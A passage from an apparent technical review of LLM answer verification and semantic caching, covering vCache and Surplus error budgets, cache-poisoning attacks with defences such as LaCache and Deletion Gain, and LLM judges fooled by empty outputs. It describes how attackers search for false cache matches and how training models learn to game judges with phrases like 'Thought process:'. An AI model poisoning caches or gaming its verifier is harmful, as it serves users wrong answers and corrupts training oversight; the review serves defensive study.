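Much of TinyV's gain in the original study came from one benchmark, whose 250 questions Xu and colleagues had chosen because their answers are hard to verify. Qwen2.5-7B's score on it rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while its average on the other three benchmarks rose by only about 0.2 points. The training problems were also ones on which Prime Verifier had failed to recognise correct answers, so TinyV had many to recover.

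Cai and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a set whose answers are mostly easy for rules to check. Rules wrongly reject fewer correct answers on such a set, so a larger share of the answers that TinyV restores will be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues used the same set and still saw a gain. TinyV may also have lacked the reference answer it was trained to use.

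Cai and colleagues found that using the language model for every verdict was worse still. All four models had lower average scores than with the rules, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6 before training to 8.7.

Using TinyV's verdicts to estimate how often the rules miss a correct answer, and adjusting the training accordingly, gave better results. If the estimated rate is m, an accepted answer gets a weight of m and a rejected one gets m − 1. This beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points for all four models. However, these weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 with the constant 1 − m subtracted from both, which in theory does not change the average direction of learning. The gain may therefore come more from dropping GRPO's usual comparison within each group than from correcting the verifier's errors.

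The evidence for hybrids also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi counted that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many MATH500 problems when given only the first 60% of their text, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. In one study, even random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. If such a model scores two or three points higher when trained with a different verifier, that is weak evidence that more accurate verdicts caused the gain.

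## How often does reusing an answer for a similar question go wrong, and can the error be bounded?

With a fixed similarity threshold, a semantic cache can give wrong answers to as many as 5% of all queries. Newer caches let the operator set a maximum error rate, and they usually stay within it. But that rate is measured over all queries, including those the model answers afresh, so the error rate among reused answers can be far above the limit. A reused answer also counts as correct whenever it agrees with the model's fresh answer, even if both are wrong.

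### From a query to a stored answer

A semantic cache handles each query in four steps:

1. An embedding model computes the query's embedding.
2. A database of embeddings returns the most similar stored query, along with the similarity between the two.
3. A rule decides whether that similarity is good enough.
4. If it is, the user gets the stored answer (a hit). If not, the language model writes a new answer, which the cache returns and normally stores for later (a miss).

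On a miss, the model generates a new answer, which the cache can compare with the stored one to check whether reuse would have worked. This check isn't possible on a hit, because there is no new answer to compare. The caches described below learn from these comparisons, which serve as labels.

The simplest caches reuse an answer when the similarity between two queries passes a fixed threshold. Their error rate tends to climb as the cache fills, probably because more queries then have a close neighbour. After 150,000 web searches, Schroeder and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.7% at a threshold of 0.99, and it was still rising.

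### vCache's rule

vCache replaces the threshold with a probability of calling the model. Let δ be the error budget, p the probability that the stored answer is right for the new query, and q the probability that the cache calls the model. A fresh answer counts as right by definition, so the user gets a right answer with probability

q + (1 − q)p.

This has to be at least 1 − δ. Solving for q gives

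q ≥ ((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p) = 1 − δ/(1 − p).

With a budget of 1%, the rule works out as follows:

| Probability that the stored answer is right | Minimum probability of calling the model |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0 |

At p = 0.95, the cache reuses the stored answer for 20% of such queries, and 5% of those answers are wrong, so the cache answers 1% of such queries wrongly. The other rows also come to 1%. The rule allows some reuse when the stored answer is as likely to be wrong as right, because it limits errors by making risky reuse rare. To apply the rule, vCache draws a random number between 0 and 1 and calls the model if the number is no greater than q.

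### Estimating whether a stored answer is right

The cache has to estimate p. vCache assumes that for each stored query, p rises with the similarity s along an S-shaped curve:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))).

Here t is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half the time, and γ sets how steep the curve is. vCache fits a separate t and γ for each stored query, using the labels from earlier misses.

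Suppose one stored query has a t of 0.90 and a γ of 50, and the budget is 1%. At a similarity of 0.96, p is about 0.95 and the cache calls the model 79% of the time. At 0.98, p is about 0.98 and the cache calls the model 44% of the time. At 1, p is above 0.99 and the cache always reuses the answer.

A curve fitted to a handful of labels could easily be too optimistic, so vCache uses a confidence band. It raises the fitted t to a higher value t′, chosen so that the true t exceeds t′ with probability below a small ε. It then multiplies the resulting p by 1 − ε to allow for the chance that t′ is still too low. A smaller ε requires a higher t′, so vCache tries many values of ε and keeps the one that allows the most reuse. In the example, with ε = 0.002 and t′ = 0.92, the cache calls the model 80% of the time at a similarity of 0.98, up from 44%. More labels narrow the band, but halving its width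 takes about four times as many.

### What the guarantee assumes

Schroeder and colleagues prove that vCache gives a correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ under two assumptions. One is that queries are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Real traffic breaks this assumption when topics shift, and so does an attacker who chooses queries to poison the cache.

The second assumption is that the S-shaped curve is correct for every stored query. The evidence for individual queries is thin. In one run on chatbot prompts, the two stored queries with the most labels had only 42 and 33, and both gave roughly S-shaped curves. The experiments also treated the fitted γ as exact and allowed for uncertainty only in t, although the proof allows for uncertainty in both.

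Even so, vCache kept its measured error below the budget in tests with three embedding models, two language models, and chatbot, classification and web-search prompts. Its hit rate kept rising as it collected labels. In one test on chatbot prompts, it answered 57% of queries from the cache with a measured error below 0.5%, while a fixed threshold made roughly ten times as many errors at a similar hit rate. But on classification prompts, vCache beat fixed thresholds only when the budget was above 1.5%, because with smaller budgets it called the model too often.

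### Thresholds when the traffic changes

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, compared these methods with their own cache, Surplus. They used five streams of prompts. Three replayed the same three kinds of prompts in random order. The other two changed in content over time, one by sorting the classification prompts by class and one by mixing several datasets. They tested each stream with error budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for 15 combinations in total. A method passed only if its error stayed within the budget in every run.

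| Method | Combinations passed | Worst error, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 10 of 15 | 5.2 |
| Threshold calibrated on the first 10% | 12 of 15 | 18.0 |
| vCache | 14 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 15 of 15 | 0.8 |

The calibrated threshold uses a method called conformal risk control. The cache first sends every query in the opening part of the stream to the model, to learn which stored answers would have been right. It then picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

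(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ,

where n is the number of labelled queries and w is the number that would have received a wrong stored answer. With 5,000 labelled queries and a 1% budget, w can be at most 49. The method guarantees the budget on average if later queries are like the labelled ones, so that their order carries no information.

Sorting the prompts by class breaks this condition, because the calibration covers only the first classes. All three of the method's failures came on the sorted stream, where its final error with a 1% budget was 11 to 13 times the budget. It stayed within budget on the other four streams, so the method works when the start of a stream is representative, but it cannot detect when the stream changes.

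vCache's only failure also came on the sorted stream, at the 2% budget. On the shuffled streams it had the opposite problem and used only 12% to 55% of its budget. One reason is that it never reuses an answer until the stored query has four labels of its own. With a 1% budget, 33% to 64% of its decisions involved a stored query with fewer. For example, it sent "credit card for very bad credit" to the model even though "credit cards for horrible credit" was in the cache, because that entry had no labels.

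The other reason is that vCache applies the budget to each query separately. If a stored answer is almost certainly right, reusing it takes up only a fraction of that query's budget, and vCache can't use the rest for another query.

### How Surplus pools the budget

Surplus applies the error budget to the whole stream. Suppose 1,000 queries arrive with a 1% budget, which allows 10 wrong answers. The stored answer has a 0.2% chance of being wrong for 500 of them, a 2% chance for 300, and a 10% chance for 200. Even with perfect knowledge of these risks, vCache's rule would reuse answers for 500, 150 and 20 queries from the three groups, giving 670 hits and 6 expected errors. A pooled rule can reuse answers for all of the first two groups, with 7 expected errors, and for 30 queries from the last group, which adds 3 more. That gives 830 hits within the same budget.

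Surplus shares labels among paraphrases to rank queries by risk. When the model confirms that a stored answer also fits a new wording, Surplus can add that wording to the same cluster and use the cluster's labels for later paraphrases. It sorts queries into 48 risk bins and allows reuse in the safest bins first. Every 100 decisions, it checks how many bins it can open to reuse while keeping a cautious estimate of the error at or below 75% of the budget.

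Surplus also audits a random fifth of the queries it would have answered from the cache, sending them to the model instead and counting them as misses. It serves four such queries from the cache for every one it audits, so each wrong answer an audit finds implies about four that reached users. If the estimated errors exceed the budget, Surplus closes bins.

Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average for any order of queries, even when the traffic changes, but it can be well off in a single run. If 50 queries in the open bins have wrong stored answers, about 40 of those answers reach users, and the estimate typically misses the true number by about 14. The evidence that Surplus stays within its budget comes from tests, not from a proof.

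The table shows results on the shuffled streams with a 1% budget. The last two columns are calculated from the published hit rates and the share of the budget used.

| Stream and cache | Hit rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all queries | Wrong answers, as a share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts, vCache | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Chatbot prompts, Surplus | 25.5% | 0.52% | 2.0% |
| Classification, vCache | 17.4% | 0.50% | 2.9% |
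| Classification, Surplus | 25.5% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
| Web searches, vCache | 3.5% | 0.41% | 11.8% |
| Web searches, Surplus | 6.9% | 0.66% | 9.6% |

Across the shuffled streams and all three budgets, Surplus had 40% more hits than vCache. In a test with a real model under heavy load, Surplus cut the average response time by 32%, compared with 24% for vCache. On the sorted stream with a 1% budget, however, vCache had the higher hit rate, at 38.9% compared with 36.4% for Surplus.

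Much of Surplus's gain comes from making more errors, which the budget permits. On the chatbot prompts, vCache with a 2% budget had more hits and fewer errors than Surplus with a 1% budget, with a hit rate of 30.5% and a measured error of 0.26%. An operator who knew how far vCache's error fell below its budget on this traffic could have set a higher budget. Surplus's advantage is that it detects such a gap from its own labels and keeps checking. On web searches, Surplus also had slightly more hits than vCache at a slightly lower error rate.

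Neither cache reused many answers on web searches. About 30% of those queries had no paraphrase in the stream, so no cache could have answered them correctly with a stored answer.

### What an error budget leaves out

An operator can find the share of reused answers that are wrong by dividing the error rate over all queries by the hit rate. If a cache answers 16.35% of queries from storage and reaches its error limit of 1% of all queries, about 6% of the reused answers are wrong. vCache had that hit rate on the chatbot prompts, but its error rate was so far below the limit that only 0.7% of its reused answers were wrong. On web searches, where its hit rate was low, almost 12% of its reused answers were wrong, although its error rate over all queries was less than half the limit.

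Pooling can also spread errors unevenly. In the example with 1,000 queries, the group of 300 gets wrong answers 2% of the time, twice the overall error budget. People whose questions tend to fall in the riskier bins will get wrong answers more often than average.

The measured error rate depends on who or what decides whether two answers match. When Cui and colleagues replaced the chatbot benchmark's labels with verdicts from Qwen3.8-27B, a stricter judge, the hit rates at a 1% budget fell to 3.0% for vCache and 4.8% for Surplus. Human reviewers were also stricter than the benchmark's labels on web searches, so by their standard the error rates would be higher than those in the table.

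Even a perfect judge of equivalence would show only that the stored answer agrees with the model's, not that it is correct. If a model always names Toronto as the capital of Canada, a cache that repeats "Toronto" makes no errors by this measure. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Many Steps into One*. They gave five small models questions that took two to four steps to answer from a database, and edited some of the facts along the way. The models' fresh answers were wrong for 62% to 92% of the queries.

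Their version of vCache stored these answers without checking them against the database, so the stored answers were only as accurate as the models. With Qwen3-8B, 37.7% of answers were correct with the cache and 37.9% without it. The cache rarely reused an answer, so most of the errors were in fresh answers. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and stronger models would make fewer mistakes for a cache to repeat. However, an error budget of this kind would not have revealed that the answers were wrong.

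Errors become more likely when facts change, because labels from before the change still make a stored answer look reliable. vCache has no procedure for retiring such answers. A simple score that goes up by one when a check finds the answer right and down by one when it finds it wrong can miss the change. If an edit raises an entry's failure rate from 5% to 25%, three checks in four still succeed and the score keeps rising.

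Zhou and colleagues weigh each result by how likely it is after such a change compared with before. A failure becomes five times as likely (25% instead of 5%), while a success becomes about a fifth less likely (75% instead of 95%). One failure should therefore count as much as about seven successes, since ln 5 / ln(95/75) ≈ 7. The method works only where a program can check stored answers against current facts, which is impossible for most chatbot replies.

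### Storing vetted answers and judging later

Another way to limit inherited mistakes is to reuse answers that people or a stronger model have vetted. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, an Apple system that does this with two caches. One holds vetted answers to common questions, and the other fills with ordinary model answers as queries arrive. Both use fixed thresholds.

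Suppose the vetted cache has an answer to "Can my dog have honey?" and someone asks "What's the word on my dog having honey?" The similarity between the two questions may fall below the threshold for reusing the answer. A language model judge could recognise the match, but waiting for it would slow down the reply. Krites therefore replies as it would without a judge, from the second cache or the model, and afterwards has the judge check whether the vetted answer would have been acceptable. If so, Krites stores that answer in the second cache under the new wording, so the next person who asks that way gets it immediately.

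In simulations, this raised the share of queries that received a vetted answer from 8.2% to 19.4% for chatbot prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for web searches. The total hit rate stayed the same, so it improved the quality of the answers but did not reduce the number of model calls.

These are best-case figures, because the simulation used the benchmark's own labels as a perfect judge. It also sent the judge every query that missed the vetted cache, however weak the similarity. Unless duplicates were removed, the judge would have to assess about 92% of the chatbot prompts and 98% of the searches. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human verdicts on 99 of 100 pairs, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 5%.

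Singh and colleagues estimate that wrong approvals add at most ε × r to the error rate, where ε is the share of judged pairs that the judge wrongly approves and r is the share of queries answered from approved entries. This estimate can be too low when real matches are rare, because wrong approvals can then be a large share of all approvals even if ε is small. It would hold if ε were instead the share of *approved* pairs that are wrong, and if people used right and wrong entries equally often.

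Krites also sets no error budget. When Cui and colleagues tested a version of it with the benchmark's labels as the judge, it exceeded the budget in 9 of the 15 combinations, by up to 2.9 times. The judge made no mistakes by the benchmark's standard, so the excess probably came from the similarity thresholds, which still determine what the cache serves.

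## What happens when someone searches for false matches?

Someone who searches for false matches will usually find them, even in a system that rarely makes mistakes on ordinary traffic. Attackers can easily cause false matches in semantic caches that lack special protection. Two defences from August and September 2026 stop most known attacks, but one can let through wrong answers that are worded like right ones. Similarly, some language models used as judges accept answers with no content, and a model in training can learn this without any human attacker.

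### Why ordinary error rates say little about a search

An error rate on ordinary traffic is an average over the texts that users send. Suppose 100 of the million texts someone could send to a cache would falsely match a stored question. If users send these texts at random, one query in 10,000 gets a wrong answer, far below a 1% error budget. But an attacker needs to find only one of the 100 and can keep trying until one works.

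One successful attack can also affect many people. In cache poisoning, an attacker sends a text that makes the model give a bad answer and that the cache wrongly matches to a common question. The cache stores the answer and may return it to everyone who later asks that question. The attacker needs no access to the cache's storage. vCache's guarantee does not cover this case.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, tried to make each of 50 ordinary questions match an entry they had planted in a cache with a threshold of 0.8. None matched without a search, but 86.9% did with one. A variant that tested most candidates on a stand-in for the cache reached 83.1%, so limiting how often a user can query the cache probably gives little protection.

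Caching services from Amazon and Microsoft were about as vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 78% to 88% of the time. Keeping the embedding model secret helps only partly, because texts prepared for one small embedding model also matched under three others in 50% to 87% of cases. The consequences are worse when an agent reuses stored actions as well as stored answers. In a test on simple tool-use tasks, the attack cut the agent's accuracy from 87.0% to 3.2%.

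### Can a key tolerate paraphrase and resist collisions?

Zhang and colleagues argue that semantic caches are vulnerable by design, and compare the caches' keys with cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short key, and a collision occurs when two different inputs get the same key. In a good cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the input has a 50% chance of flipping each bit of the key. Similar inputs therefore get unrelated keys, and an attacker learns nothing from a near miss about how to get closer to a collision.

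A semantic cache must give paraphrases nearby keys, or it would miss them, so a small change in the text usually makes a small change in the key. An attacker can therefore edit a text step by step, moving its key closer to the target's. Loosening the threshold makes this easier.

This argument is convincing for keys that match by nearness, but it does not apply to every way of matching meaning. If a program converts strings to NFC and then applies a cryptographic hash, canonically equivalent strings share a key, and other collisions are as hard to find as they are for the hash alone. The conflict arises because nobody has such a canonical form for everyday English.

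Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical bound. If h is the cache's hit rate and v is the probability that reusing the stored answer would be valid, then

Pr(wrong answer | hit) ≥ 1 − v/h.

If a cache answers 40% of queries from storage but reuse would be valid for only 30%, at least a quarter of its hits must be wrong. If it answers only 20% from storage, the bound is −0.5, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative. The bound is informative only when the share answered from storage, h, is greater than the share for which reuse would be valid, v. A cautious cache keeps h well below v, as vCache and Surplus did on web searches.

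The bound also has no term for similarity, paraphrase or an attacker, and it would hold for a cache that returned stored answers at random. The argument for a conflict therefore depends on the comparison with hashes and the experiments.

### Simple defences and what they cost

The most reliable protection against other users is to give each user a separate cache, as MeanCache does by running on the user's own device. An entry planted by an attacker then reaches only that attacker. But users no longer benefit from each other's questions, so the hit rate falls and the operator stores many near-identical entries.

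Another defence adds a secret random string, called a salt, to every text before embedding it. An attacker who does not know the salt cannot compute the keys exactly, but the salt shifts all the embeddings in a similar way, which preserves much of the similarity between them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, salting lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

A filter can also reject text to which a small language model assigns low probability. This catches gibberish, but attack texts can be fluent. In *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 65% to 97% of attack texts still produced a hit with such a filter, compared with 80% to 97% without it.

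### LaCache: comparing the start of the answer

Liang and colleagues' system, LaCache, checks the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, a language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. LaCache compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer, again by embedding similarity, and reuses the stored answer only if this score also reaches a threshold. An attacker can choose any wording for the question but has less control over the answer, which has to differ from the genuine one to do harm.

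Liang and colleagues state this idea as a theorem with two assumptions. Let y be the genuine answer and y* the malicious one, let d be the distance between embeddings, and let L be a distance at which LaCache can distinguish two texts.

- **Separability:** the full answers are far apart, with d(y, y*) > L/C for some constant C between 0 and 1.
- **Prefix coherence:** the first k tokens keep enough of that distance, with d(yₖ, y*ₖ) > a^(n − k) · d(y, y*). Here n is the length of the shorter answer and a is a constant between 0 and 1.

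If both hold and k > n − ⌊log_a C⌋, the openings are more than L apart. LaCache then detects the attack with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the probability that its index gives the same key to two texts that far apart. In a test on 500 unrelated pairs, p was 0.

The condition on k can be hard to meet. If the shorter answer has 100 tokens, C is 0.5 and a is 0.9, then log_a C is about 6.6, which rounds down to 6, so k must exceed 94. For long answers, the case for checking only 20 tokens therefore depends more on measurements than on the theorem. The measurements support this case, because among pairs of answers longer than 20 tokens, the distance between the openings averaged 93% to 101% of the distance between the full answers.

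In the main tests, LaCache cut the share of attack texts that produced a hit from 79–95% to 0–4%. These figures count only texts that had already made the model give the malicious answer. One type of attack did better, producing a hit 14% of the time. LaCache still reused answers for 85–93% of harmless paraphrases, compared with 95–100% without the check. Writing the opening tokens takes about 50 to 110 milliseconds per query, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73–97% of the computing savings of an unprotected cache.

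They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. They adapted 200 texts from each of two attacks; none got through from one attack, and four got through from the other. Attacks that placed the harmful content later in the answer succeeded more often, with 34 of 200 attempts (17%) getting through. In 29 of those, the model gave the complete genuine answer first, and the harmful part often contradicted it. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes the attack implausible. Some readers might still act on the harmful addition, especially if it did not contradict the answer.

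Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt passes with probability q, the probability that at least one of N independent attempts passes is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Liang and colleagues estimate that the two main attacks would need about 125 to 164 attempts for an even chance of success. Ordinary limits on traffic might well catch that many attempts.

The most serious objection is that LaCache can accept a wrong answer worded like the right one. Liang and colleagues give the example "The capital of Australia is Sydney", whose opening had a similarity of 0.824 to that of the correct answer. LaCache would accept it because their threshold for that combination of models was 0.70. It would also accept the claim that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level, which scored 0.827. A threshold of 0.83 would reject both, but it would also reject more than a tenth of harmless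 paraphrases, since about 10% of them scored below 0.734.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover subtle misinformation, which they consider harder to plant and of limited use to an attacker. This view seems too optimistic for questions about doses, dates or prices, where changing one word or number can do harm.

### Deletion Gain and the Answer Check

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, the source of the information-loss argument, Zhang and colleagues propose a defence against such answers. Their team overlaps with the one behind *From Similarity to Vulnerability*. They assume that the model answers any plain rewording of a question correctly. A poisoned entry must then contain both a rewording of the target question, so that it matches, and extra text that changes the answer. Deleting the extra text should make the stored question more similar to the new one,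 whereas deleting part of an ordinary paraphrase usually makes it less similar.

For a stored question k and a new question q, the Deletion Gain is

DG(k, q) = maxₛ cos(s, q) − cos(k, q),

where s runs over shortened versions of k and cos is the cosine similarity of the embeddings. To produce these versions, the program cuts k into four equal parts and also into two-word pieces, and keeps every unbroken run of parts or pieces. It does not have to find the exact boundary of the extra text. If the pure rewording is more similar to q than k is by a margin m, and some shortened version has an embedding within a distance e of the rewording's, the gain is at least m − e.

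One worked example has these three texts:

- New question: "What is the death date of Samuel Blackwell?"
- Stored question: "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?"
- Stored answer: "Samuel Blackwell died on April 12, 1945."

The two questions have a similarity of 0.974. Without "1945", the similarity rises to 0.996. This gain of 0.022 exceeds the threshold of about 0.003, so the program flags the entry.

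Deleting harmless text can also raise the similarity between a stored question and the new one. Deleting "Please tell me" from a stored question about the longest English word raised the score from 0.939 to 0.986. The Answer Check therefore tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. It raises an alarm if the answer contains a word from the deleted text that isn't in the new question, or if the deletion makes the stored question clearly less similar to the answer. The program rejects the entry about Blackwell because its answer contains "1945". It reuses the answer about the longest word because that answer repeats nothing from "Please tell me".

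With thresholds set to reject 5% of good matches, the two checks together blocked 82.0%, 95.6% and 98.2% of the poisoned entries in three classes of attack. Rejecting a good match adds only one extra call to the model. The next table shows the share of attacks that ended with a user receiving the attacker's answer.

| Defence | Wrong answers, disguised | Wrong answers, undisguised | Unrelated answers |
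|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Higher similarity threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| Language model judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0.0% |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

These results support the objection to LaCache. It stopped every unrelated answer but let through more than half of the successful attacks that used undisguised wrong answers. It blocked 39.3% of the disguised attacks, but that figure understates how well it did. Most of those attacks fail even without a defence, often because the stored answer is not the attacker's, and a correct answer does not need to be blocked.

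The two new checks are also fast. They add about 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds to each hit, because the program embeds the shortened versions when it stores an entry. The language model judge took 4.4 seconds.

The checks were less effective in other conditions. Across four embedding models, they blocked 70.5% to 82.0% of the disguised attacks. On another set of questions they blocked 65%, compared with 51% for a higher threshold. The checks also fail to catch most ordinary near misses, because two different questions can look alike without containing any extra text to remove. On real chatbot prompts with a threshold of 0.90, 84.2% of all hits were invalid. The checks rejected 30.6% of all hits, or about a third of the invalid ones.

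Zhang and colleagues tested several attackers who tried to evade the checks. In one test, the attacker knew the thresholds, saw the Deletion Gain score of each attempt, and refined 12 candidates over two rounds. This attacker succeeded 26.2% of the time without the defence and 2.5% with it. An attacker who also knew the exact wording of the victim's future question succeeded 58.7% of the time without the defence and 8.7% with it. Spreading the extra text through the question made it harder to detect, but the model no longer gave the attacker's answer.

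These results are encouraging, but the defence's designers ran the tests, and two rounds is a short search. The checks also depend on the stored question including everything the user sent. If a cache stores only the last message of a conversation, the checks cannot detect the influence of earlier messages. And if the model already answers a question wrongly, an attacker needs no extra text, so there is nothing to delete.

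### Judges that accept answers with no content

When a language model serves as a verifier in training, the model being trained can act as the attacker, though it does not intend to deceive.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only opening phrases such as "Thought process:", with no solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs eventually consisted of that one phrase.

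Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and short opening phrases. The table shows how often each judge marked them correct across five sets of questions, and its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers with human labels.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one response on one set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
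|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o but accepted empty responses more than four times as often. It was also much easier to fool than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Five of the six models date from 2024, and the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

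Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to 0%. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself instead of comparing the response with the reference. But on open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

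Applying rules first and a language model second is also vulnerable to false matches, because the model may accept an empty response that the rules have rejected. A sensible precaution is to have the program check that the response contains an answer before sending it to the model. This would block responses that contain only blank spaces or an opening phrase, but not every other pattern that the model might wrongly accept.

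### Repairing the judges

Zhao and colleagues trained a more robust judge, Master-RM, by adding 20,000 examples of the failure to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Each added example contained only the first sentence of a solution and was labelled as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses on average and at most 2.9% in any one test, although none of the test phrases appeared in the added examples. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was 94.5%, so it had not simply learned to reject more.

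Most of the improvement seems to come from ordinary training as a verifier. An earlier judge, trained from the same model (Qwen2.5-7B) on the 160,000 examples alone, accepted 1.1%, down from 12.6% before training. The added fragments helped most in the worst case, cutting the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Gupta and Joshi point out that Master-RM's resistance has been shown only on fixed responses, not while another model trains against it. They also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues that did include such training. With an unprotected judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Across two datasets, eight runs collapsed, but none of the eight did when the judge was trained further on the responses that had fooled it. A new search still found responses that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Each repair removes the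 false matches already found, and a longer search may turn up others.

Discriminative verifiers may be safer than generative ones. A generative verifier writes out its verdict as text, often after some reasoning, while a discriminative one outputs a score or label. Gupta and Joshi report that in tests by Huang and colleagues, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers remained robust. This fits the earlier result that a verifier without written reasoning survived training. However, the finding comes from one study of mathematical answers, and discriminative verifiers might have weaknesses that simple patterns do not expose.

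The rates for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 do not show how judges released in 2026 would perform. Newer models may well reject a lone colon, but they could still accept other false matches that a search would find. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study in which Liu and colleagues tested judges that reason before giving a verdict. Models trained against these judges learned to produce outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for the final evaluation, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Those tasks had no reference answer, so the result applies only indirectly to answer checking.

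Combining several judges may help less than expected, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In another study in the review, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and also trying to fool the verifier.

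## Does rewriting the input into a standard form make a model more reliable or safer?

Rewriting a prompt before a model answers it has helped only to a limited and uneven extent. In one mathematics test, a vote over the answers to several wordings of a question beat the average single wording, but rarely beat the benchmark's original wording. As a defence, rewriting stops many attacks that depend on exact strings, but often fails against attacks in ordinary language. Training a model to respond similarly to equivalent prompts avoids the rewriting step, but may not protect against kinds of variation that the training didn't include.

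### How often rewording changes the result

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models questions from four benchmarks, each in several wordings that had passed their tests for equal meaning. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics. The researchers turned off random word choice in the models so that differences in the answers would come from the questions' wording.

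Overall accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But in the worst cases, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result for 23% of questions, and 47% had conflicting results.

Graders labelled factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and some of these changes were between the last two. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's result changed for 21.8% of the questions, although its accuracy only fell from 9.1% on the original wording to 6.8% by majority vote. With so few correct answers, at least a quarter of the changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted.

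In their follow-up, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility as the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. They tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. For 55% of TruthfulQA questions, the median model answered some wordings correctly but not others. The figure was 37% for MMLU and 20% to 24% for GSM8K, MATH-500 and a tool-use benchmark. It was 6% for SimpleQA, where the models failed most questions in every wording.

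If a question has accessibility A, the chance that k randomly chosen wordings all get a correct answer is Aᵏ. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ. The same formula applies to an attacker's repeated attempts on a cache.

Suppose two models each answer half of all prompts correctly. The first gets half of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording. The second gets every question right in half of its wordings. If a question is asked in five wordings, the first model has a 50% chance of answering at least one correctly and a 50% chance of answering all five correctly. For the second model, those chances are 97% and 3%. Someone who can retry and recognise a right answer would prefer the second model, but an operator who needs all users to get the right answer would prefer the first. Among 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal average accessibility,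 these two measures (at least one correct and all correct) ranked the models in opposite orders about half the time.

Rewording a question also changes whether the answer is correct more often than random sampling does. With sampling turned on, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same TruthfulQA wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right.

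Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more consistent across different wordings of a question. When Faghih and colleagues switched it on in Qwen3 models, average MMLU accuracy fell by 3.0 points, and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

### Three ways to use rewriting

The simplest design rewrites the prompt once. A second model, the paraphraser, rewords the prompt, and the main model answers only the new version.

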